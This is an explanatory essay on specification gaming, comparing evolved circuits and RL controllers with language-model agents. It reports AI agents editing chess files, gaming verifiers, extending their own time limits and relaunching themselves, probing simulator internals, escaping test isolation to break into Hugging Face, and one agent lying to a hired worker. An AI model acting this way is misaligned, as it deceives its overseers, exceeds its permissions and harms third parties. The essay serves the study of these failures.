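A second version of the Qwen model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, had a hidden score of −9.1 in Boat Race. When the researchers told it to complete laps, its score rose by 31 points to 22.0, so much of the original failure was probably confusion about the task. They stress that the new score was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved with no stated goal. Confusion could also look like good behaviour. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the highest possible hidden score because it walked onto the shutdown tile, mistaking it for something to collect.

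The reinforcement-learning results are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible score. Before training, they scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between the visible and hidden scores. After training on Boat Race, all four moved back and forth over a single tile, much as the CoastRunners agent, trained without human data, had circled its lagoon. The two largest ended with about 22 visible points and about zero hidden points.

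Honest laps had earned Qwen3-235B-Thinking 24 visible points, so the evaluator barely distinguished them from the loop. Δr in the odds formula was therefore close to zero, and the outcome depended on the prior. With Prophet's patches, the human prior tended to favour the correct solution in such ties. In Boat Race it favoured the exploit, because the models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap.

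In Absent Supervisor, the largest model scored about 40 visible points, roughly the maximum, but only about 25 hidden points. A visible score that high leaves little room for penalties, so the model may have been taking the shortcut mainly when the supervisor was away. Its hidden score had also risen far above the minimum, so training taught it the task and the exploit together.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including finer-grained credit for individual steps, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for randomness, but none removed the exploits. A prompt that urged the model to question the obvious move only delayed the shortcut.

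### Chess against an unbeatable opponent

A chess study by Palisade Research made this kind of exploit widely known in early 2025. As TIME reported, Palisade asked seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them, and gave them a text box to reason in. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 tried to hack the game without the researchers suggesting it. The slightly older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers nudged them. In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and then edited the file that stored the pieces' positions.

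All of these models had learned from a lot of human text, so a human prior alone did not determine what they did. o1-preview and R1 were among the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Palisade suspected that this training led them to hack the game. But models from different companies also differ in many other ways. The finished version of o1 did not hack the game, although the preview had, and the later o3 hacked it more often than the preview. Reasoning training evidently did not always produce the behaviour.

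### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A better test of the effect of reinforcement learning compares the same model before and after that training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this comparison in eight settings, each with an easy exploit. In one, an agent can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the agent has to summarise an article, but the file is empty and the scoring code checks only the format of the answer. In a third, a customer-service agent can withhold the link to a rating form from angry customers. In the two settings based on programming problems, one of the tests requires a wrong answer, so an honest program can't pass them all.

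The researchers tested four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest rise was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average, the rate rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301% in coding ones. Reasoning training uses many coding problems, so the models may have practised similar exploits during training.

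Some of the increase reflects greater capability rather than a greater tendency to cheat. The earlier models often made too little progress on complicated tasks, such as the one with the missing article, to have a chance to cheat. The trained models also mentioned the loopholes more often in their reasoning, but this may only reflect a change in what the models write down.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models that could be compared exploited more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models among the six exploited at least as often with no reasoning as with it, so exploits don't always depend on a written plan.

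Reinforcement learning can accidentally teach models to cheat if the training tasks are faulty. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes a set of expert-written problems where the research group Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions. Training a model on the faulty problems would reward it only for getting around the grader, not for reasoning correctly. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features that the task description didn't mention.

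The starting model also affects how quickly a model learns to use exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for some. In separate experiments, GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on examples of hacking then hacked other coding problems much more readily than fine-tuned Qwen 3 models did. Both families learned from human data, so a human prior alone doesn't predict how often a model will take an exploit.

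A model that has learned to reward hack may also do so in other contexts. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* finds this in a model trained on hacks that do little harm.

### A checker that accepts a list of names

Much reinforcement learning for reasoning uses an automatic checker, or verifier, to score answers. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied what happens when the checker tests too little. They gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a short logical rule that picked out the eastbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the answer for each train, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". A checker that only compares the labels accepts this list, even though the list contains no rule.

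Helff and colleagues caught this by renaming every train and car and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of old names fails.

The GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which had been through this kind of training, used the shortcut repeatedly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and a reasoning model called Ministral, which had not, never used it. GPT-5-mini took 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Difficulty had an even larger effect, with 40 shortcuts across all models on the ten easier levels of the test and 458 on the ten harder ones.

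These comparisons have the same weakness as the chess study, because the models differ in more than their training method. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model, identical except for the checker. The copy trained with the label checker increasingly produced answers that passed only under the original names, while the share of such answers stayed near zero with the renaming checker. GenProg's deletions had a similar cause, since its tests did not check the features it removed. But when Qi and colleagues improved the tests, GenProg found no good patches to replace the exploits.

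In some answers, GPT-5 worded the list to look like a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0 or car 1" and so on through the other named cars. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign that training may reward concealment. A simpler explanation is that the task asked for a rule, so the model put its list in that form. The results come from one kind of logic puzzle, and the rates may be quite different on other tasks.

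### Telling models not to cheat

Language models often exploit less when they are told not to, whereas Thompson's circuits could not take instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, and the rate fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but the coding exploits fell much less.

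The researchers also let models give up on impossible tasks. When allowed to skip the missing article, every model but Grok made up a summary less than 3% of the time, and Grok's rate dropped to 7%. Letting models give up on the faulty coding problems helped less. Across all the settings with impossible tasks, the option greatly reduced exploits by OpenAI's and xAI's models but not by the others. So some of the original exploits occurred because the tasks offered no acceptable way to fail.

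A developer can forbid a specific exploit only after thinking of it, and most of the old evolutionary cases are exploits nobody had thought of. Small changes in wording can also have large effects on the rate, as *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found in four scenarios with OpenAI and Anthropic models, so a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

In evolving populations, exploits spread because cheating programs leave more descendants. In one run, for example, the 69 best scheduling programs all skipped transactions. Agents that work in teams might also pick up an exploit by copying a teammate, with no selection and no change to their weights. A rate measured on agents working alone would not include exploits picked up this way.

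### Rates for recent models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it has some of the newest figures on how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its benchmark averages the cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared store of software files. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

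*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports how often 20 models cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. Google's models cheated more often, from 8.0% of runs for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

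Three other benchmarks give different results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for rule-breaking in cybersecurity tests, where models search for a hidden string of text called a flag. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's rates, each based on 475 runs. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, measures shortcuts such as copying someone else's work or using a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports its figures.

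| Benchmark | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0% | A DeepSeek-R1 model: 13.9% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%; GPT-5.4: 14.1% |
| CheatBench | Claude Opus 5.5: 11%; Muse Spark 1.3: 39% | Gemini and DeepSeek: 75%; Grok: 78% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% | Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |

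The benchmarks define cheating differently, so the rates in the table can't show a trend over time. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is almost three times as high on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's benchmark. But the ranking of developers is fairly stable. Claude models were at or near the low end in all four benchmarks. They also had the lowest rates in the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, where Grok 4 had the highest.

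Benchmarks built on ordinary tasks may understate how often models cheat on hard ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes cheating as quite common when AI agents work for long periods on very difficult tasks, and says the agents don't make it clear in their output. This is one user's experience rather than a measured rate, but it agrees with the train puzzles, where the shortcuts were concentrated at the hardest levels.

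Even at the lowest rate, a 0.8% chance of an exploit per run, 87 independent runs have an even chance of producing at least one. A developer who runs an agent that many times and keeps the highest-scoring run could well end up with an exploit.

### Human restraint or later training?

These low rates could have come from the human prior. People write a lot about fairness and honest work, and a model that imitates them may pick up their reluctance to cheat. The low rates could also have come from later training that penalised cheating, or from better checkers that never rewarded it.

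The prior can't explain the differences between developers. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models were all pretrained on huge collections of human text, which probably overlap heavily, yet their exploit rates on Gray Swan's benchmark range from below 1% to above 60%. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also thinks, based on its own tests, that how much a model cheats depends heavily on how its developer trained it, including alignment training, and not only on how capable it is.

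Reinforcement learning also raised the exploit rate in all four pairs of open models tested before and after it. The newest commercial models have presumably had far more reinforcement learning, so where their rates are low, something else in their training has probably counteracted the increase. Developers publish too little about that training for outsiders to know what did so.

The human prior still matters. A model that has learned a general concept of cheating from human text could generalize from a few corrections to many new situations, while a network without that concept might need a correction for each exploit. The fine-tuning experiment on minor hacks shows this kind of generalization, though of harmful habits. If the persona selection model is right, training against cheating works partly by selecting a more honest character from those the model has already learned.

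To separate the two influences, a developer could test one model at several stages: after pretraining, after reinforcement learning with sound checkers, after the same training with checkers that can be fooled, and after training against cheating. If restraint comes from the prior, a model that can carry out the exploit when asked should already show restraint after pretraining. The test would also need exploits unlike any the developer had trained against. Restraint that came from specific corrections should weaken on these, but a general tendency to avoid cheating should carry over. Some of these exploits should be low-level, such as gaining speed from a simulator's rounding errors, because human writing contains few rules about them and a model may not treat them as cheating.

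Such tests would have to rule out a third explanation, that models behave well because they suspect they are being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw a model mention this suspicion, but they could see only part of most models' reasoning, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Greater capability can raise the rate by making more exploits possible. The US standards agency, NIST, reviewed how agents solved Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions. Only o3 and GPT-5, the newer and more capable models, solved challenges by finding published solutions online, and GPT-5 did so more often.

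### Knowing that a solution is unintended

A language model can often describe both what the user wanted and how its own solution falls short, whereas the circuit that picked up radio signals could not represent the oscillator Layzell wanted. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, older systems mostly stumbled on exploits, while recent models often reason about how their work will be scored and exploit the scoring on purpose. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale. Many of these rationales treated the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

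A capable model can weigh an exploit against the alternatives. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes experiments with tic-tac-toe and chess in which a model could hack the game or give up points for a hint. As the penalty for taking the hint rose, the most capable models hacked steadily more often, but weaker models such as GPT-OSS showed no such pattern. Evolution also responds to penalties, but only by generating and scoring many candidates, whereas the capable models adjusted within a single game.

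A model that recognises an exploit could also report it, but current models do this unreliably. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit to them and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some models may really have misunderstood the rules and, if so, their exploits were more like Layzell's evolved radio than deliberate fraud.

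Researchers disagree about what to call such behaviour. "Reward hacking" originally described agents that exploit a reward during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some people still use it only in that sense, while others apply it to exploiting any evaluator. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued for separate terms. The two kinds of exploit have different causes. The CoastRunners agent circled its lagoon because the points it earned there were changing its network. When o1-preview edited the chess file, it received no reward and its weights stayed the same, so the cause must lie in its earlier training or in how it understood the request.

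The single term can also lead readers to conclude that these models want reward. Alex Turner argued against this in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, on the grounds that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not produce an agent that cares about reward. If so, a model that edits tests may have learned to make tests pass, or to finish a task by any available means, without having reward as a goal.

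*Why do models task game* reports experiments that changed what DeepSeek V4 Pro believed about its situation. The rate of gaming depended on whether the model expected oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. A crude habit would not respond to such details. But the results are compatible with Turner's view, because a model that wanted its work to be accepted would also care about the grader.

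Only cases where the score and the task conflict could provide evidence of reward-seeking. One of the eight settings with the highest exploit rates in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study is a multiple-choice setting where the prompt includes a remark that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. A model trying only to answer correctly would have ignored the remark, but models that chose the wrong answer may have been following what they took to be the user's instruction rather than seeking reward.

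Critics of the chess study also question the word "cheating". Editing the board during a tournament is plainly cheating, but a model alone in a test environment, with access to the game's files and an instruction to win, might reasonably treat editing them as allowed. Defenders of the study reply that other models received the same instruction and played normally, which suggests a difference in motivation, though it could also be a difference in interpretation. Explicit bans are a better test. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exploit and told the models not to use it, most rates fell, so misunderstanding may account for part of the original behaviour. But some models used the exploit anyway, and misunderstanding is much less likely to explain that.

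## Do planning agents leave their intended domain as evolved circuits did?

The evolved radio took its signal from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, outside the circuit board that Layzell expected the search to use. Agents built on language models have also left their intended domains. In July 2026, some of them broke into another company's systems while taking a test. But they left through a different process than the evolved circuit did, and the process affects which departures are possible.

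Blind search has to try a way of leaving its intended domain before it can use it. Layzell's algorithm did not need to represent radio waves, because they were already present in the laboratory. A planner predicts the outcome of each possible plan and acts on the one with the best prediction, so it can find a way out of its domain without having tried it. It can also form a twenty-step plan in which only the last step is rewarded, which blind search would almost never complete.

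The drawback is that a planner depends on its predictions. If they leave out radio waves, no amount of planning will produce a radio. If they are too optimistic about something, the planner may choose a plan that works only in its predictions. More planning makes this second problem worse. Suppose that

predicted value = true value + error

and that a planner compares *n* plans that are all equally good, with independent errors drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the best prediction is then just the one with the largest error. That error averages about 1.5 if the planner compares 10 plans and 3.9 if it compares 10,000. The planner is using its own model as an evaluator, and the winning plan exploits it.

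### Searching inside a learned model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a learned model being exploited in this way. The model imitated a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They used these recordings to train neural networks to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. Together, the networks formed a *world model*, a learned imitation of the game. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation and tested it in the real game.

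In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the imitation from shooting, or made fireballs vanish as they started to form. Neither was possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. The world model was unreliable in situations unlike those in its training data, and the controller could steer toward those situations. The controller also received the world model's internal state as an input, which was like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

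A temperature setting controlled how random the learned game was. The table lists average scores for controllers trained at different temperatures. Random play scored 210 in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the learned game but slightly worse than random play in the real one. At a temperature of 0.10, a high score in the learned game took no skill, because the monsters never fired whatever the controller did. Higher temperatures added randomness, which made the learned game's flaws harder to rely on, much as testing an evolved circuit on several chips makes it harder to rely on the quirks of one. Too much randomness made the learned game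 so hard that the controller learned less.

This controller reacted to each moment rather than planning, and an evolution strategy had selected its weights by their score in the learned game. It also had no human prior, since the world model learned from random play. But a planner that uses a learned model also searches for whatever scores well in that model, so it faces the same danger every time it plans.

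Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, tried to reduce that danger with a prior. They note that when a powerful planning algorithm searches a learned model, its plans often look "more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". An adversarial example is an input tuned to make a network give a wrong answer, like the static that AlexNet labelled as a familiar object. Their system, Diffuser, learns its prior from recorded data, as an estimate of which *trajectories*, or whole sequences of situations and actions, are usual. To make a plan, it starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, while a second network steers the plan toward higher predicted reward. The agent carries out the first action and then plans again.

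Diffuser aims to draw plans from the distribution

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) × h(τ)

where τ is a trajectory, p(τ) is its probability under the learned prior and h(τ) is larger for better trajectories. When the aim is to maximise reward, h(τ) is exp(total reward). This is the formula for training with a KL penalty again, with β = 1 and trajectories in place of answers, so an implausible plan can still win if its predicted reward is high enough.

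A side experiment suggests that the prior matters. Janner and colleagues used Diffuser's trained network only to predict what would happen and let a conventional planner choose the actions. On simulated walking and running tasks, this combination did no better than random, while the full Diffuser system scored close to the best earlier methods. A likely reason is that the planner exploited the network's errors, but conventional planners have other weaknesses. In a set of mazes, one averaged 16 points to Diffuser's 120, even though it had the true rules of the maze and so no errors to exploit.

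*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) continues research on planners that generate whole trajectories. A planner with this kind of prior can produce paths that were not in its training data. Diffuser, trained only on straight paths, could join two of them into a V. This is useful in a maze, but it also means that the prior can assign a high probability to a departure from the intended domain if every step is familiar.

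Computer programs generated the maze and block-stacking data Diffuser was trained on, so its prior wasn't a human one. Language models have learned from many accounts of people working through tasks, where it is ordinary to open a settings file, change a limit and run the program again.

### Familiar steps in software

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that left its intended domain by writing and editing code. The system uses a language model to propose machine learning research ideas, write the code, run the experiments and write a paper. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Dharna and colleagues reproduce an edit that changed the limit from two hours to four. In another run, the system wrote code that relaunched its own script, and the number of running processes grew until someone intervened.

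The system didn't learn to raise its time limit from a score, because the researchers used existing language models and didn't train them on the results of the experiments. The behavior more likely came from pretraining, since programmers often respond to a time-out by raising the limit. Random mutation could also have changed the limit with a single edit, but it would have been no more likely to change that number than any other in the file.

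It's debatable whether the longer limit was an exploit, because a four-hour experiment can be sound. A clearer exploit in the same project stayed within the intended domain. Some of the system's ideas for language models leaked information to the model about the upcoming text it was supposed to predict, which improved the score without improving the model.

Some departures also helped. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder for one type of experiment, and the agent fixed this in every run that produced a paper. A strict ban on changing anything but the experiment could have blocked that fix as well as the longer time limit.

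A later version of the system adds selection to planning. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tries many versions of an experiment and carries the best-performing one into the next stage. If a version did well because it left the intended domain, the search could keep it and build on it, as evolution would.

Agents in the CausalGame benchmark left their intended domain by reading. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to design drones by setting a defence value for each of seven parts. An agent could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, and it saw damage reports only for those that came back. In some scenarios, a working antenna helped the enemy detect the drone, so most survivors returned with a broken antenna. Strengthening the antenna looked sensible but was a mistake, which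 the agent was supposed to discover by experiment.

An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which could run commands on its own computer, often investigated the simulator's software instead. It requested a list of everything the simulator could do, then used administrative functions that revealed the hidden settings. In one session it concluded that conditions would change before the final test because the scenario's name contained the words "trap" and "shift". It had collected no data that pointed to this. Blind search could not have used this clue, because using it required understanding the words.

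Chen and colleagues then found that agents repeated the leaked name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials across 13 models, and stronger models generally did so more often. In those trials, the drones' survival rate was on average 18.5 percentage points higher than after the researchers hid the name.

These figures probably overstate how often agents searched for a shortcut. The simulator included the name in its reply to a request about the available actions, so an agent could see it without leaving the task. Using the administrative functions was a clearer departure from the task, but Chen and colleagues describe it for only one model and don't say how often it happened.

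The size of the benefit is also puzzling. One model's survival rate rose from 66% to 94%, but the researchers calculate that even the best designs survive only 78% to 85% of the time, so a hint about the right design can't explain the whole increase.

The DeepSeek agent often gained nothing by probing. It used up its steps, and in many runs it never submitted a valid final design. An evolutionary search would have quickly eliminated this behavior because it lowered the score, but the agent repeated it across runs because the benchmark didn't change its weights.

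### Looking for answers at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a far more serious departure. In July 2026, the company was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got around the isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity.

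According to OpenAI's first account, the evaluation prompted models to pursue advanced exploitation, and the company had switched off the filters that normally prevent it. Hacking was therefore part of the task, but the agents left the intended domain by attacking targets that weren't part of the test. At least one of them noted that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope". Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's report and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

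The agents didn't start with a plan to attack Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible, and some used riskier methods the longer they reasoned.

OpenAI found that agents that were not supposed to be able to communicate often began doing so after one left a note in a shared system as a memory aid. Other agents came across the note and worked out that they could use the system to exchange messages. They went on to share discoveries and divide up the work, including many steps that brought no reward by themselves. Evolution also builds on accidents, but it needs a higher score to preserve each one, whereas these agents could see the use of a message board from a single example.

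Along the way, the agents found security flaws that nobody had known about. A planner that knows what kinds of flaws software tends to have can therefore test for them and use what it finds in its next plan, so it isn't limited to facts it already has. It still needs some idea of what to look for, whereas the evolutionary search that produced the radio needed none.

Reward probably contributed too. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had helped produce the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks it may have carried over to the test. If so, selection on a score gave the agents a general habit of probing, as it gave Layzell's circuits their sensitivity to radio signals, and the agents found the particular targets by reasoning and exploring.

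Much of the cheating could not have raised the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer to their task by a shortcut. But some had read the test's published paper and code, which required an agent to find the answer by exploiting the intended weakness, and they warned the others that the answer alone might not count. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents found the answer. In many cases, agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer.

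These agents were trying to satisfy an inaccurate model of their evaluator, much as the Doom controller had learned to beat an inaccurate model of a game. Blind search can't make this mistake, because it responds only to the scores it receives. An engineer can use Layzell's scoring formula to explain why a radio scored well, but an investigator explaining what the agents did at Hugging Face also needs to know how they expected OpenAI to score them.

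Some agents refused to take part. One read the messages and wrote that this was "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another paused because it had no authorisation, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO". OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of public ChatGPT. This account is OpenAI's own, although METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a separate investigation on the same day.

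### Coils, circuits and missing cases

The closest recent parallel to the radio on physical hardware is a neural network that controlled a tokamak, a machine that holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Researchers working with the Swiss Plasma Center trained the network using reinforcement learning. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) explains that the network learned by interacting with a simulator. On the real machine, it read the magnetic sensors and sent commands to all 19 control coils.

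Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, describes an experiment that surprised the physicists. The controller kept the plasma stable partly by using coils meant for a different purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists feared it would eventually break, and they asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it.

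The evolved radio used a physical effect that nobody had modelled. The tokamak controller, by contrast, learned its strategy in a simulator, so the simulator must have included the coils' effect on the plasma. The designers had left out the drawbacks of using the coils. A planner with the same simulator and objective could have found the same strategy.

The controller had no human prior. Riedmiller says a person would never have used the coils this way, because engineers know it is bad for the machine. A system that had learned from engineers' designs would probably have proposed it less often, as the steering view predicts.

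The table compares how each system came to leave its intended domain.

| System | Human prior? | What it used | What led it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | No | Radio signals from nearby computers | Scores on a real circuit board |
| Doom controller | No | Errors in a learned game | Scores in that game |
| Tokamak controller | No | Coils with another purpose | Rewards in a simulator |
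| The AI Scientist | Yes | Its own time limit | Probably familiarity with programming |
| CausalGame agents | Yes | The simulator's settings and scenario names | Reading and testing its software |
| OpenAI's agents under test | Yes | Computer systems outside the test | Reasoning, one another's messages and probably habits from training |

All the systems in the table that had a human prior left their intended domain through software. Dharna and colleagues' collection has the same split: its two exploits on physical hardware are the radio and the tokamak, while its exploits by pretrained models involve software or people. In one case, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to block bots, and it told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment. Researchers had suggested hiring someone and relayed the messages, but the model came up with the lie itself. The collection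 has no case of a pretrained system exploiting a physical effect that its designers had failed to model, though it is a selection of anecdotes, so such cases may exist elsewhere.

Lack of opportunity may be enough to explain the gap. Thompson's search ran on a real chip, but language-model agents have done most of their work in software, where they can read the rules and trials take little time and few resources. Even an agent that designs circuits would normally write a high-level description that other programs turn into switch settings, so it would have little chance to select for the stray effects of a particular board.

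Some cases may also have gone unnoticed, as the radio nearly did. A pretrained system's physical exploit could be just as hard to spot, especially if the rest of its design looked conventional.

Human priors could also make such exploits rarer, because people mostly describe components by what they are for. But engineers have also written a great deal about electrical interference, and a model that has learned from their work may well represent the fact that a copper track can act as an aerial. A seemingly unconnected cell on one of Thompson's chips affected the rest of the circuit, and only trials on that chip could reveal this. An agent with access to the chip could run those trials, or write an evolutionary algorithm to run them, and could then find effects that it would not have predicted from its prior.

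If lack of opportunity is the main limit, agents that control laboratory instruments and robots should find physical exploits as they get more trials on real equipment, but if the prior is the main limit, such exploits should stay rare. An experimenter could test this by giving a language-model agent Layzell's board, his scoring formula and as many trials as his search had, with computers running nearby. The agent would set the switches directly and see only the scores. If it produced radios about as often as evolution did, lack of opportunity would be the better explanation. If it kept building ordinary oscillators even when a radio would have scored higher, and the experimenter had checked that it could build a radio when asked, that would be evidence for the prior.
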